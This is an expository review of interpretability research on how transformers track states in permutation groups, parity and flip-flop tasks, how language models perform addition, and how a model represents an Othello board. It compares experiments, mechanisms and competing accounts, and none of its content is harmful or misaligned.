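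These heads help explain how the parity-associative models obtain the parity, but the scores measure only attention. Ablating the heads would show whether the models need them. If they do, ablation should make the models confuse odd states with even ones while keeping their other information about the state.

The associative models had a different attention pattern. Their strongest attention links, traced back from the last position, formed branching trees whose links covered wider stretches of the sequence in later layers. The trees had redundant and crossing branches, possibly because the model computes the states at several positions with overlapping trees.

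In parity-associative models trained on S₃, the final representations of the six states lay at the corners of a triangular prism, with the three even states on one triangular face and the three odd states on the other. Each even state was directly opposite an odd one, forming three pairs. One direction in activation space therefore represents parity, and the two directions perpendicular to it represent which pair the state belongs to. This is the decomposition of S₃ into a two-way counter and a three-valued component, although different models paired the states differently.

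The geometry was less complete for S₅, which has 120 states. In a three-dimensional view of one model, the states again separated by parity, but otherwise they formed only four clusters, according to the position of the first object, and states within a cluster overlapped. Li and colleagues leave open how these models represent and combine everything except parity, so they describe the parity-associative algorithm in less detail than the associative one.

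Parity-associative models first learned the parity for all 100 positions and only then the exact states, whereas associative models learned both together, gradually extending them to longer sequences. Associative models also tended to converge faster and to a lower loss. Some models never learn the exact states throughout the sequence. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026), Zhang and Li report that small transformers trained from scratch often track only the coset class beyond a short initial stretch, which for S₅ means only the parity.

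### What determines the algorithm

Li and colleagues trained models of several sizes with up to 12 different orderings of the data. Size had little effect on which algorithm a model learned, while architecture and starting weights mattered more. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms, whether or not they were pretrained. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if pretrained and the parity-associative algorithm if they started from random weights.

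The two families differ in several ways, including how they encode position and whether attention and the MLP run in sequence or in parallel. The experiments did not vary these features separately, so they don't identify the cause.

The researchers could also steer which algorithm a model learned by first training it on an intermediate task. Models trained first to predict only the parity of a sequence went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm. This worked even on pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise favoured the associative algorithm.

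Another intermediate task had the opposite effect. Li and colleagues generated documents from the six S₃ symbols, giving each document a random mixture of four topics that each favoured certain symbols. Models trained from scratch to predict the next symbol in these documents always went on to learn the associative algorithm. Training on documents of completely random symbols did not change the proportion of models that learned each algorithm, so practice at predicting the next symbol is not enough.

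The effect of the topic documents is puzzling because the order of their symbols carries no information, which might be expected to encourage counting and hence the parity-associative algorithm. A second set of topics gave the same result, so the effect is less likely to be an accident of one particular mixture.

The researchers also tried starting training with short sequences, where they assumed parity would be less useful. They trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 permutations, then 25, 50 and finally 100. Two models learned the associative algorithm and three learned the parity-associative one, which was similar to the results without this treatment.

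Li and colleagues used a simpler test than patching to classify so many models. After 10,000 training steps, they checked whether a model's parity predictions stayed accurate on longer sequences than its state predictions did. The proportions therefore depend on this behaviour reliably showing which algorithm a model learned, as it did in the models they also patched and probed.

### A stricter test of the associative algorithm

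Li and colleagues stress that a model using either algorithm must show that algorithm's signature, but that the signature doesn't prove the model uses the algorithm. A network with the associative signature, for example, could gather exponentially more of the sequence with each layer but keep separate details about individual permutations instead of combining them into one update. It could also combine blocks of uneven length, or rely on memorised results for common blocks. The researchers expect the real mechanism to be more complicated than either algorithm.

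A stricter experiment would test what a block's representation contains. In the associative algorithm, a block matters only through its combined effect. Take the S₃ updates a (213), b (132) and c (231) from the earlier example. The blocks a b c a and c c c a both have the combined effect 213. Suppose the whole sequence is

a b c a b a c a

with the final state 231. The experimenter would make two changes to the representation of the first four updates:

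1. **Same effect:** replace it with the representation of c c c a. The answer should remain 231, although the first two of the four updates are different.
2. **Different effect:** replace it with the representation of c c c c, whose combined effect is 231. The last four updates have the combined effect 321, so the answer should change to 213.

The first change tests whether the model has discarded the details of the block. The second tests whether later layers combine the block in the predicted way, because the algorithm specifies which of the six states should result. Li and colleagues checked whether patching restored the original answer, which is a weaker requirement.

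To run this test, an experimenter would first have to find where the model represents a block. The overlapping trees make this harder, since a model may hold several copies of that representation and use another when the experimenter changes one. If the test succeeded for many blocks of different lengths, the experimenter could measure the faithfulness of the whole circuit, which the signatures do not establish.

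### When layers share their weights

None of the models that Li and colleagues examined tracked states one step at a time. Looped transformers, which run the same block of layers repeatedly, did learn step-by-step solutions in more recent experiments. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026), Zhang, Hu and colleagues trained looped transformers to track states in S₄, A₅ and other groups. They read off the model's answer at every position after each loop, and recorded the loop after which each answer stopped changing.

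The way this number grows with the length of the sequence, n, distinguishes the algorithms. It should stay constant for a constant-depth shortcut, grow with log n if the model combines blocks, and grow in proportion to n if the model moves along the sequence. In models that learned S₄ or A₅, it grew in proportion to n. The correct answers spread from the start of the sequence at a steady rate, which depended on how many loops the model had during training. For S₄, the rates were:

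| Loops in training for n inputs | Positions solved per loop |
|---|---|
| 2n | 0.51 |
| n | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2.00 |
| n/4 | 4.00 |

In other runs, the number of loops grew only with the logarithm of n. For 32 inputs the models had eight loops. Combining the inputs in pairs would have taken only five, but the models again learned to move along the sequence instead, at about two positions per loop. With eight loops they got about 69 per cent of the 32 states right, and with 16 loops about 97 per cent.

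Zhang and colleagues also used patching to check that the answers they read off reflected the network's computation. When they replaced the activation at one position after one loop, the resulting errors spread to later positions at the same rate as the correct answers had. They argue that training produces this algorithm because the loops share weights, not because of what the network can represent.

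In *Inside the Loop* (2026), Sesodia, Sock and colleagues used a task that requires applying one permutation repeatedly. The prompt listed 16 nodes arranged in a cycle, with the links in random order, and the model had to say which node it would reach after a given number of hops. They compared a looped model, which ran a block of four layers eight times, with an ordinary model of 32 separate layers. At the learning rate they had chosen for the looped model, the looped model learned the task in all five runs and the ordinary model in none.

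The ordinary model could represent a solution, because it learned the task in four of five runs at a lower learning rate. It also learned the task in two of five runs at the original rate when Sesodia and colleagues added a training loss at three of its intermediate layers. The comparison with the looped model doesn't fully isolate the effect of sharing weights, because the looped model also started from different initial weights and received a signal marking each loop.

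The solutions also differed internally. On questions with four hops, probes found successive nodes along the path a few layers apart in the looped model. In the ordinary model trained at the lower rate, they found no node beyond the start in the first 25 layers, then all four within the next five. When the ordinary model was trained with the extra losses, probes found the nodes gradually across the layers, much as in the looped model. So the same architecture can learn to arrange the computation differently depending on how it is trained.

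## When do learned shortcuts fail, and does the mechanism predict the failure?

In the parity construction by Liu and colleagues, attention adds up the inputs and an MLP looks up whether the total is odd or even. Training can fill in this lookup table only for totals that occur in the training data, so Liu and colleagues predicted that a model using this shortcut would fail on unfamiliar totals. A recurrent network should still work on them because it updates the parity at every input instead of using a table.

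### Unfamiliar totals and longer sequences

To test the prediction, Liu and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of 40 bits in which 0 and 1 were equally likely. They then tested the models on sequences of the same length with 5 to 95 per cent ones. At 10 per cent, a sequence contains four ones on average, and about one training sequence in 11 million has four or fewer. The transformers' accuracy fell sharply as the share of ones moved away from half. The recurrent network, an LSTM, made no mistakes at any share.

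When the researchers sorted the test sequences by their number of ones, accuracy fell as that number moved away from the usual 20. This fits the prediction, but the transformers did worse on sequences with few ones than on sequences with many. The simplest version of the account implies the opposite, because the models have to give the parity at every position, so small totals occur near the start of every training sequence and only very large totals are new.

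Liu and colleagues suggest that the models had linked totals to positions, so that a total of 4 was familiar at position 8 but not at position 40. Shifting the position numbers at random during training greatly improved accuracy on sequences with few ones, which supports this explanation. The mechanism predicted that errors would depend on the total, but explaining which totals caused the most errors required a further assumption.

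The same models, trained on sequences of 40 inputs, were also much less accurate on longer sequences of up to 128, both on parity and on nested brackets. The LSTM again made no mistakes. A random sequence of 128 bits contains about 64 ones, so both the number of ones and the later positions are new to the models. Shifting the position numbers by up to 400 during training gave the models practice with later positions and helped considerably on both tasks. Removing the position numbers also helped considerably, but neither change made the models fully accurate. Unfamiliar totals could explain the remaining errors on parity, but they are a less obvious explanation for the bracket task, where the nesting was never more than four deep.

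Liu and colleagues fixed both kinds of failure by having the model write out each state directly after the input that produced it and adding a bias that made attention favour recent tokens. Without the bias, writing out the states did not improve accuracy on longer sequences, because the model could ignore what it had written and compute the answer from the inputs as before. The bias pushed the model to use the last written state. With both changes, the transformer stayed accurate at every share of ones and every length they tested.

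### Errors in a one-bit memory

Parity requires counting, but transformers also make errors on a task that only requires remembering one bit. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) trained models on sequences of instructions to write, ignore or read, each followed by a bit. After "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read", the correct bit is 0. A two-layer transformer can solve the task exactly by attending to the latest write.

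Each sequence had 256 instructions. In training, 80 per cent were "ignore" on average, and the rest were divided equally between "write" and "read". The researchers tested the models on sparse sequences, with 98 per cent "ignore" instructions, and on dense ones, with 10 per cent. All of these sequences could occur in training, but many would be extremely rare.

The transformers looked perfect on new sequences like those in training, but on both sparse and dense sequences they made occasional errors, which Liu and colleagues call attention glitches. The error rates varied greatly between runs that differed only in random seed, and even between moments in the same run. A one-layer LSTM trained on a twentieth as much data was perfect on these tests in all 100 training runs.

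The way attention works suggests why both kinds of sequence are difficult. The softmax never gives a position a weight of exactly zero, so ignored instructions dilute the information from the latest write. If each ignored instruction gets 2 per cent as much weight as the write, ten of them together get a fifth as much, but 100 get twice as much.

In dense sequences, a head can give older writes more total weight than the latest one. Suppose its score falls by 0.5 for each step back, the latest write is 1, and the three instructions just before it all wrote 0. The weights are then in the proportions 1 to 0.61, 0.37 and 0.22. The three older writes add up to 1.20, so the head retrieves more of the wrong bit than of the right one. The chance that three given instructions are all writes is about 1 in 1,000 in training, but about 1 in 11 in dense sequences. A model whose scores fall too slowly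 can therefore still perform almost perfectly in training.

A model that looked only at the last few tokens would also fail on sparse sequences. But it would have to guess at most of the long distances, whereas the trained transformers were mostly right. Looking only at recent tokens also would not explain the errors on dense sequences.

Liu and colleagues then trained 10,625 transformers to find a remedy. Penalising spread-out attention cut the errors roughly tenfold, but a head that attends sharply can still pick the wrong position. One small model attended to the first write in the sequence instead of the latest. Larger models and longer training helped somewhat. Strong dropout, which blanks out random parts of the embeddings during training, worked well on sparse sequences, and fixed position embeddings worked best on dense ones. None of these settings reliably removed both kinds of error.

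Training on a mixture of sparse and dense sequences worked much better than anything else, but only 6 of the 25 models trained this way made no errors. The mechanism therefore predicts which kinds of sequence are risky, but not which individual sequences a particular model will get wrong.

Liu and colleagues also put the task into ordinary words for pretrained language models with around 10 billion parameters. These models could do it from examples, but they made rare errors, which became more common as the sequences grew longer. The researchers suggest that such glitches cause some of language models' reasoning errors, but they did not test this.

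### Tracking a class instead of a state

An answer can be partly right in a way that shows what the model has tracked. Take the updates a (213) and b (132) from S₃. Doing a and then b gives 312, while b and then a gives 231. A model that registered one a and one b but not their order could not distinguish these results, only determine that the state is even. In a longer sequence, any of the three even states may be the right one, so its best guess would be right about a third of the time.

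The even states form one coset class and the odd states another. Coset classes are equal-sized groups of states that a model can distinguish even when it cannot distinguish the states within each group. A₄, the 12 even permutations of four objects, has three such classes of four permutations each. They correspond to what a permutation does to the three ways of splitting four objects into two pairs: 12 with 34, 13 with 24, and 14 with 23. Each permutation either leaves these three pairings in place or rotates them by one or two steps. The class that leaves them in place contains the permutation that moves nothing and the three that swap two pairs of objects at once. To follow the class, a model only has to add up the rotations and take the remainder after division by 3.

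Zhang and Li found that a four-layer transformer trained on A₄ did just this. Its inputs were sequences of 100 permutations, and it had to give the state after each one. From position 17 onwards, it named the right class 99.96 per cent of the time and the exact state 24.98 per cent of the time. If a model tracks the class but has to guess within it, we would expect

exact accuracy = class accuracy / class size

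which gives 99.96 / 4 = 24.99 per cent. This formula has no parameter that the researchers could have adjusted to fit the data.

A model could also reach that figure by arbitrarily and strongly favouring one member of the class. The researchers checked the probabilities, which the model divided almost evenly among the four members. Probes could read the class from the model's activations but did little better than chance at telling the members apart. The same design reached 99.26 per cent exact accuracy on counting modulo 8, where each class contains a single state.

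Results on other groups rule out an explanation based on the number of classes. One group with 24 elements also has three classes, but each has eight members. Models that predicted the right class for this group predicted the exact state about 12.5 per cent of the time, or one time in eight. On A₅, where all 60 states belong to a single class, transformers of this kind did no better than chance.

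### What a model can know without the order

Zhang and Li proved that a model given only the number of times each update occurred can always work out the class, but for sequences of three or more inputs it can make no finer distinction that holds for every sequence. The counts do reveal more in a few cases, such as when every update leaves everything in place and the final state is therefore certain. With random inputs from the whole group, the advantage from such cases shrinks quickly as the sequence grows. Zhang and Li's bound limits exact accuracy on A₄ to 25.7 per cent after 17 inputs, and the limit approaches 25 per cent for longer sequences.

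To test whether trained models ignored the order of earlier inputs, the researchers shuffled them. In 28 runs on seven groups, this changed a model's output probabilities very little at positions beyond the range where the model was exact. The result supports the count-based account but doesn't prove that order has no effect.

Some models used the order of the updates but tracked only a class of states, not the exact state. The 24 permutations in S₄ fall into six classes of four, according to how they rearrange the three ways to split four items into pairs. These classes combine like the permutations in S₃, so a model needs the order of the updates to track them. A three-layer transformer trained on odd permutations named the right class almost every time up to position 20, and 72 per cent of the time at position 100. When it named the right class, it chose the exact state about a quarter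 of the time. Zhang and Li found such intermediate solutions in 5 of 21 runs on seven groups, so a partly trained transformer does not always fall back on input counts.

Much longer training did little to make the answers more exact. In one run on S₄, a four-layer model was trained for five million weight updates. By the end, it gave the exact state at least 75 per cent of the time at each of the first nine positions. From position 17 onwards, it gave the right parity 99.67 per cent of the time, but when the parity was right, it gave the exact state only 8.28 per cent of the time, close to the one in 12 expected from guessing among the states with that parity.

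The training signal may explain why the model stopped there. Each example pushes the model towards one member of a class, but different examples push it towards different members. When Zhang and Li added these pushes together for nine models at position 40, they mostly cancelled out, leaving only about 1 to 3 per cent of their combined size. However, none of their attempts to alter the training signal extended the stretch of exact answers, so the cancellation is only a possible cause.

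### Why other transformers track the full state

These results seem to contradict earlier experiments in which transformers tracked permutations of four or five objects almost perfectly. Sequence length cannot explain the difference, because those experiments also used 100 inputs. Pretraining alone does not explain it either. The main model of Li, Guo and Andreas was pretrained, but Liu and colleagues started from random weights and still reached 98.7 per cent accuracy on S₄ with 12 layers.

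Depth is the more likely explanation. When Liu and colleagues varied only the number of layers, the best four-layer model reached just 27.1 per cent on S₄. Four layers can cover 16 of the 100 positions by combining updates in pairs, and Zhang and Li's model was exact on nine positions, which is within that range. S₄ does have a solution whose depth does not grow with length, but it may need more than four layers, and training may not find it.

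The two sets of results may show the same pattern. A four-layer model that was correct for the first 16 positions and then tracked only the parity would score 16 + 84/12 = 23 per cent on S₄. The median four-layer model in Liu and colleagues' experiments scored 22.9 per cent. But an average over positions doesn't show where the errors were, and the same calculation fits their two-layer models less well.

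Other differences may have made Zhang and Li's task harder. Their models were half as wide, and each input could be any of the 24 permutations in S₄, compared with eight in the earlier experiments. They also report the range across runs, whereas the 98.7 per cent figure is the best of 20 runs.

### Recurrent networks track different classes

How a network computes the state also affects which classes it can use. Consider the even permutations of five objects, A₅, and suppose a network records only the locations of objects 1 and 2. There are 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of locations, and each leaves three possible states. A network that processes one update at a time can keep this record current, because each update determines where the two objects go from their present locations.

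The same record is useless for combining blocks. If the first block moves objects 1 and 2 to places 4 and 5, the network needs the second block's effect on places 4 and 5, which a summary covering only places 1 and 2 doesn't include. Zhang and Li proved that summaries can always be combined this way only if they divide the states into classes of a special kind, called normal. Parity and the pairing classes are normal, but the 20 classes based on two objects are not. A₅ has no useful normal classes, so such a summary has to record either the block's full effect or nothing about it.

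In Zhang and Li's main survey, standard transformers learned only normal classes, as we would expect if they combine blocks or count inputs. Recurrent networks also learned other classes. On A₅, three LSTMs and three GRUs (another type of recurrent network) all went through a stage where they tracked two of the five objects and chose the exact state about a third of the time. All six then learned to track the state almost exactly, although one LSTM later lost this ability.

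This match between mechanism and errors does not strictly follow from architecture. Zhang and Li found a non-normal stage in a transformer that feeds representations from earlier positions back into itself. Mamba-2, a recurrent model, often stopped at the same classes as the transformers.

To test whether the recurrent networks used the class internally, the researchers averaged the state of one layer for each of the 20 classes during this stage. They then found the directions in which the averages differed most, three in four of the networks and seven in the other two. They ran the network on two sequences and copied only the state's components along those directions from one run (the donor) into the other (the recipient).

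Suppose objects 1 and 2 are at places 4 and 5 in the donor run and at places 2 and 3 in the recipient run. After the researchers copy the chosen components from the donor to the recipient, an input that moves whatever is at places 4 and 5 to places 1 and 2 should make the network predict a state with objects 1 and 2 at places 1 and 2. Over the next 50 inputs, the predictions followed the donor's class 90.0 to 99.9 per cent of the time. Copying the whole layer state worked only slightly better. When the researchers copied everything except the chosen components, the predictions followed the recipient's original class 89.1 to 99.9 per cent of the time.

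This is strong evidence that the chosen components encode the class, because we can predict how the transferred class should change with each new input. In the four networks with three directions, the 20 averages also lay almost exactly at the corners of a regular dodecahedron, and an input approximately rotated them onto one another's positions.

### Models that write out their states

*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) examined how a model similar to GPT-2 combines the last state it wrote with the next input. The tasks used three groups with 60 elements, including A₅. The prompt listed all the inputs, and the model then wrote the states one after another.

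Activation patching showed that the MLPs did most of the computation. A₅ has 60 possible states and 60 inputs, which give 3,600 combinations, and exactly 60 of these lead to each resulting state. Many neurons in the last layers were each active mainly on the combinations that lead to one particular state. The researchers could match 90 per cent of the neurons in the last MLP to a resulting state in this way.

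Zhang and colleagues also measured the overlap between the sets of neurons active on pairs of prompts, dividing the number of neurons active on both prompts by the number active on at least one. The overlap was close to 1 for prompts that led to the same state and close to 0 for prompts that led to different states. They conclude that the model contains an automaton.

The overlap is less decisive than it seems. The neurons raise the score of the state the model is about to write, so prompts with the same correct answer would probably activate similar neurons in any model that answers this way. The evidence does show that the model has learned the transition table, but tracking a sequence also requires attention to fetch the right state and input every time.

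Errors in the written states test which of them the model uses. A wrong state earlier in the list did almost no harm, but when the latest state was wrong, accuracy on the next one fell to 1.7 per cent. The mechanism predicts this failure because every update in a group is reversible, so applying the right update to a wrong state always gives another wrong state. After training on sequences with such errors, the model was right 89.6 per cent of the time. Probes could read the true previous state from its activations up to the last MLP, so it had apparently learned to get that state from somewhere other than the last written token.

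Writing out the states helped with some changes in the data but not with longer sequences. In one test, each training sequence drew its inputs from only one of several subsets of the group, and the test sequences mixed the subsets. The transformer that wrote out its states handled the mixture perfectly, but an LSTM that did not write them out failed. In another test, the researchers trained the transformer on sequences of up to 20 inputs and tested it on longer ones. It got 99 per cent of sequences entirely right at length 20, 24 per cent at length 24, and none at length 30, while the LSTM was still perfect.

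The transition table does not depend on length, so the model is most likely to fail at finding the right input. In the successful repair by Liu and colleagues, each input was close to the previous state. Here all the inputs came first, and at every step the model had to find the next one in a list longer than any it had seen in training.

### Removing the written steps again

A model can also learn to solve a task by writing out intermediate states, then learn to do without them. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to write out every state, then gradually deleted states from the training examples until the model had to give the final state directly. Most of their tasks were modular counters with 15 to 25 inputs.

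Four-layer transformers could not learn these tasks when trained from the start on only the final state. When trained with all the states written out, they learned the tasks and also handled test sequences whose inputs had unusual totals. Gradually deleting the intermediate states often produced models that were accurate on ordinary test sequences without writing any of those states, but these models were much less likely to handle unusual totals. In two runs that the researchers followed closely, performance on unusual totals worsened step by step as they deleted more states.

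We would expect this if the model replaces a step-by-step procedure with a sum and a lookup. The experiments give little sign that deep models instead carry out one step of the procedure per layer. Some single-layer models succeeded, and with the same total number of parameters, wider models learned a modulo-7 counter with 25 inputs more often than deeper ones did. More layers improved performance on unusual totals for parity, but not for counting modulo 3 or 5.

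Counters modulo a prime number were the hardest to learn in this way. For example, models succeeded less often with 11 and 13 than with 14, 15 and 16. A counter modulo 15 can be split into two smaller counters, modulo 3 and modulo 5, which together determine the result. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that a transformer can use this split to save width. They suggest that smaller solutions are easier to learn. This would explain the results for 14 and 15, but not for 16, because their construction does not split a counter modulo 16 into separate smaller counters.

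Tsilivis and colleagues' theoretical result on parity points more directly to the lookup as the source of the failures. They proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn to compute the parity of a hidden set of bits with written steps, then absorb those steps and give the right answer for every possible input. This model never fails on an unusual total because its MLP is fixed in advance to return 0 for every even number and 1 for every odd one, so training only has to find which bits to add. In the experiments, the MLP also had to learn the remainders from examples, and they believe this is the main reason the trained models failed on unusual totals.

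## Do models trained on ordinary text use such algorithms?

In the permutation and parity experiments, researchers trained each model on the task they then examined. A model that learns only from ordinary text may not form the same algorithms. Addition is a useful test because many pretrained models can add small numbers without special training. It also involves modular counting, as parity does, because the last digit of a sum is a count modulo 10.

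### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied the four basic arithmetic operations in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. Each model reads a small number as a single token, so it must produce the whole answer in one pass. Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the middle and late layers compute the result. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, this circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 when the researchers replaced all activations outside it with their averages.

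The circuit needed only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, and many of these responded to a simple pattern. On the prompt "226 − 68 =", for example, one neuron was active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. If a second neuron supported numbers ending in 8 and a third supported numbers from 155 to 165, each of the three would support many wrong answers, but only 158 would get support from all of them. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, because the neurons' rules work side by side, in no particular order.

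The researchers sorted 91 per cent of the important neurons into types of rule. This figure depends on categories they defined by eye. They counted a neuron as following a rule if the overlap between its strongest inputs and the rule's exceeded 60 per cent.

The ablations are better evidence. Zeroing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems where their rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. Accuracy on other problems fell by less. In a second test, the researchers chose which neurons to remove using only the numbers in a problem and its correct answer. Removing these neurons lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply.

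The rules also help explain the model's mistakes. Problems the model got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than problems it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. In Pythia-6.9B, the rules accumulated gradually during training, and the researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method.

### Rotating a number

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models got right 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent of the time. They propose that each model places a number a on a helix, described by a itself and by the pair

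cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each pair works like the hand of a clock that goes round once every T numbers. To add two numbers, the model would add the angles. For 36 + 59, measured in turns and ignoring complete ones, this gives:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum of angles | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 0 |
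| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 | 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | 95 |

The slowest clock is enough to identify 95, but its positions for 95 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise could confuse them. The faster clocks separate neighbouring numbers much better. Suppose the model scores each candidate by adding the cosines of its angular distances from the answer on the four clocks. The correct answer, 95, scores 4 and 96 scores only 1.12. However, 85 scores 3.81, because only the slowest clock distinguishes it from 95.

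To test whether models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in their fitted helix in place of the real activation. In GPT-J, the real activation raised the logit of the correct answer by up to 8.34, the helix by 7.21 and a polynomial with the same number of terms by 3.09. The helix also did better than the nine directions in which the activations varied most, which raised the logit by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect. These results are strong evidence that the models use periodic representations when they add. On integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the helix did worse than those nine directions, so it may not capture everything these models represent about a number.

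Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the steps in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. But the researchers could not isolate the rotation. Adding angles requires products such as cos(a)cos(b), and they did not find where or how the model computes these. They acknowledge that the models may use rotation together with other methods.

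### How an attribution graph works

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic approached addition without assuming a particular representation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built attribution graphs, which map how parts of a model contribute to one output on one prompt. The method works as follows:

1. Train a substitute for the model's MLPs out of units called features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training penalises the use of many features at once, which tends to give each one a narrower and more readable meaning.
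2. Run the substitute on a prompt with the original model's attention weights. At each layer and position, add an error term equal to whatever the substitute got wrong.
3. Calculate each feature's contribution to every later feature by multiplying its activation by the weight between them.
4. Remove the features and connections with the least influence on the output, then group and label the remaining features by hand.
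5. Inhibit some of these groups in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

For example, suppose a feature has three inputs: one feature with activation 2 and weight 1.5, another that contributes −1, and an error term that contributes 0.5. Its total input is (2 × 1.5) − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. We can trace the first two contributions further back through the graph, but not the third, because error terms have no inputs and no readable meaning.

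The error terms make the substitute's output match the original's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way. Without these terms, the best substitute for a small 18-layer model chose the same most likely next token as the original in only half of the test cases. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted with more than 80 per cent confidence. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed features in both models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew over further layers.

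The graphs also do not explain why attention goes where it does. In a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but it does not show that an induction head found "Sally" by matching the word before it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that earlier methods explain this case better.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from these successes, and even in these cases the graphs capture only a small part of the mechanism.

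### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The graph for 36 + 59 contains two main paths, along with a third of intermediate precision:

- **Rough size:** features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for that combination, which activates one for sums near 92.
- **Last digit:** features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates features for sums ending in 5.

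The numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate off by less than five is enough to pick the right one. An estimate of 92 is closest to 95, but an estimate of 89 would be closest to 85. Neither path needs a separate step for carrying the 1, because the estimate already includes the ten from 6 + 9.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the activation of selected features. Reversing the feature for a number ending in 6 suppressed the last-digit path but left most of the rough-size path active. The model then answered 98, as one would expect if it had added 9 and 9 as the last digits. But when they reversed the feature for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. The experiment supports the separation of the two paths better than it supports any exact account of how each one works.

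The features for pairs of endings act like entries in a memorised addition table. There is a mathematical reason for such an intermediate step. Let f(a, b) be the total input to a neuron or feature, measured from the threshold at which it becomes active, when the inputs come separately from the two numbers. Then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. A feature for "the sum is 5" would need both totals on the left to be positive. At least one total on the right would then also be positive, and the feature would wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore needs at least one step between the separate numbers and a general feature for their sum.

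When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got its answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. The graph does not show these steps. They point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through whatever weight changes lower its loss. The model's account of its method is therefore weak evidence about the mechanism, even when the answer is right.

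The same features work in ordinary text. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 dates from 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Something similar may happen in Llama. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) trained probes for periods such as 2, 5 and 10 on addition problems, and the probes showed similar patterns in questions about hours, months and weekdays, although none of those cycles has length 10.

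### Where the accounts agree and conflict

The three accounts overlap. A clock with a period of 10 and a feature for "ends in 5" can both represent the same last digit, and a clock with a longer period carries information about rough size. Ameisen and colleagues describe their features as high- and low-precision versions of the rotation method, and they also found many of the rules that Nikankin and colleagues had described. Kantamneni and Tegmark mainly describe how a model represents numbers, while the other two accounts describe the units that read and write those representations.

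The rotation and lookup-table accounts conflict over how a model combines two numbers into a sum. Rotation applies the same operation to every pair of angles, whereas a lookup table has separate entries that the model must learn, so it could get the last digit of 6 + 9 right but that of 7 + 8 wrong. Both accounts are compatible with finding one helix for the inputs and another for the sum. Some important features also fit the rotation account poorly, such as those for numbers that start with 95.

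Different models may use different methods, but this cannot explain the whole disagreement, because both Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. To decide between the accounts, researchers could look for the products that rotation requires. They could also damage the entry for one pair of digits and test whether the model still adds other pairs with the same sum correctly.

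How numbers are split into tokens probably matters too. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models from scratch on addition. When the answer took several tokens, the models had to compute each token as a sum modulo 1,000, which led to circular representations. When the answer was a single token, several strategies worked, and the representation depended on the training algorithm. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites studies that found components for carrying in models with 7 billion parameters, so the absence of a carry in Claude 3.5 Haiku may not generalise to other models.

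A good representation of numbers does not guarantee a general procedure either. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), a change improved the representation, but accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits. The shortcuts for parity also failed on unfamiliar lengths.

### Boards and streets

Addition gets from two inputs to an answer in only one step. In a game or a journey, each move changes what is possible later, so a model may have to track the current state.

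Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues tested this with the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without showing it the board or the rules. Using probes, they could read the contents of each square from the model's activations. When they altered the activations to represent a different position, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal in that position. This is evidence that the model used its representation of the board to make predictions.

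The dispute is about how the model computes that board. Nikankin and colleagues cite a 2024 investigation, *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, which found that the same kind of model relies on many separate rules. The two findings are compatible, since a collection of narrow rules can fill in a board that later layers use. Nikankin and colleagues argue that such rules could be enough to predict legal moves reliably in a board game, but they think no heuristic is likely to cover every possible result in arithmetic.

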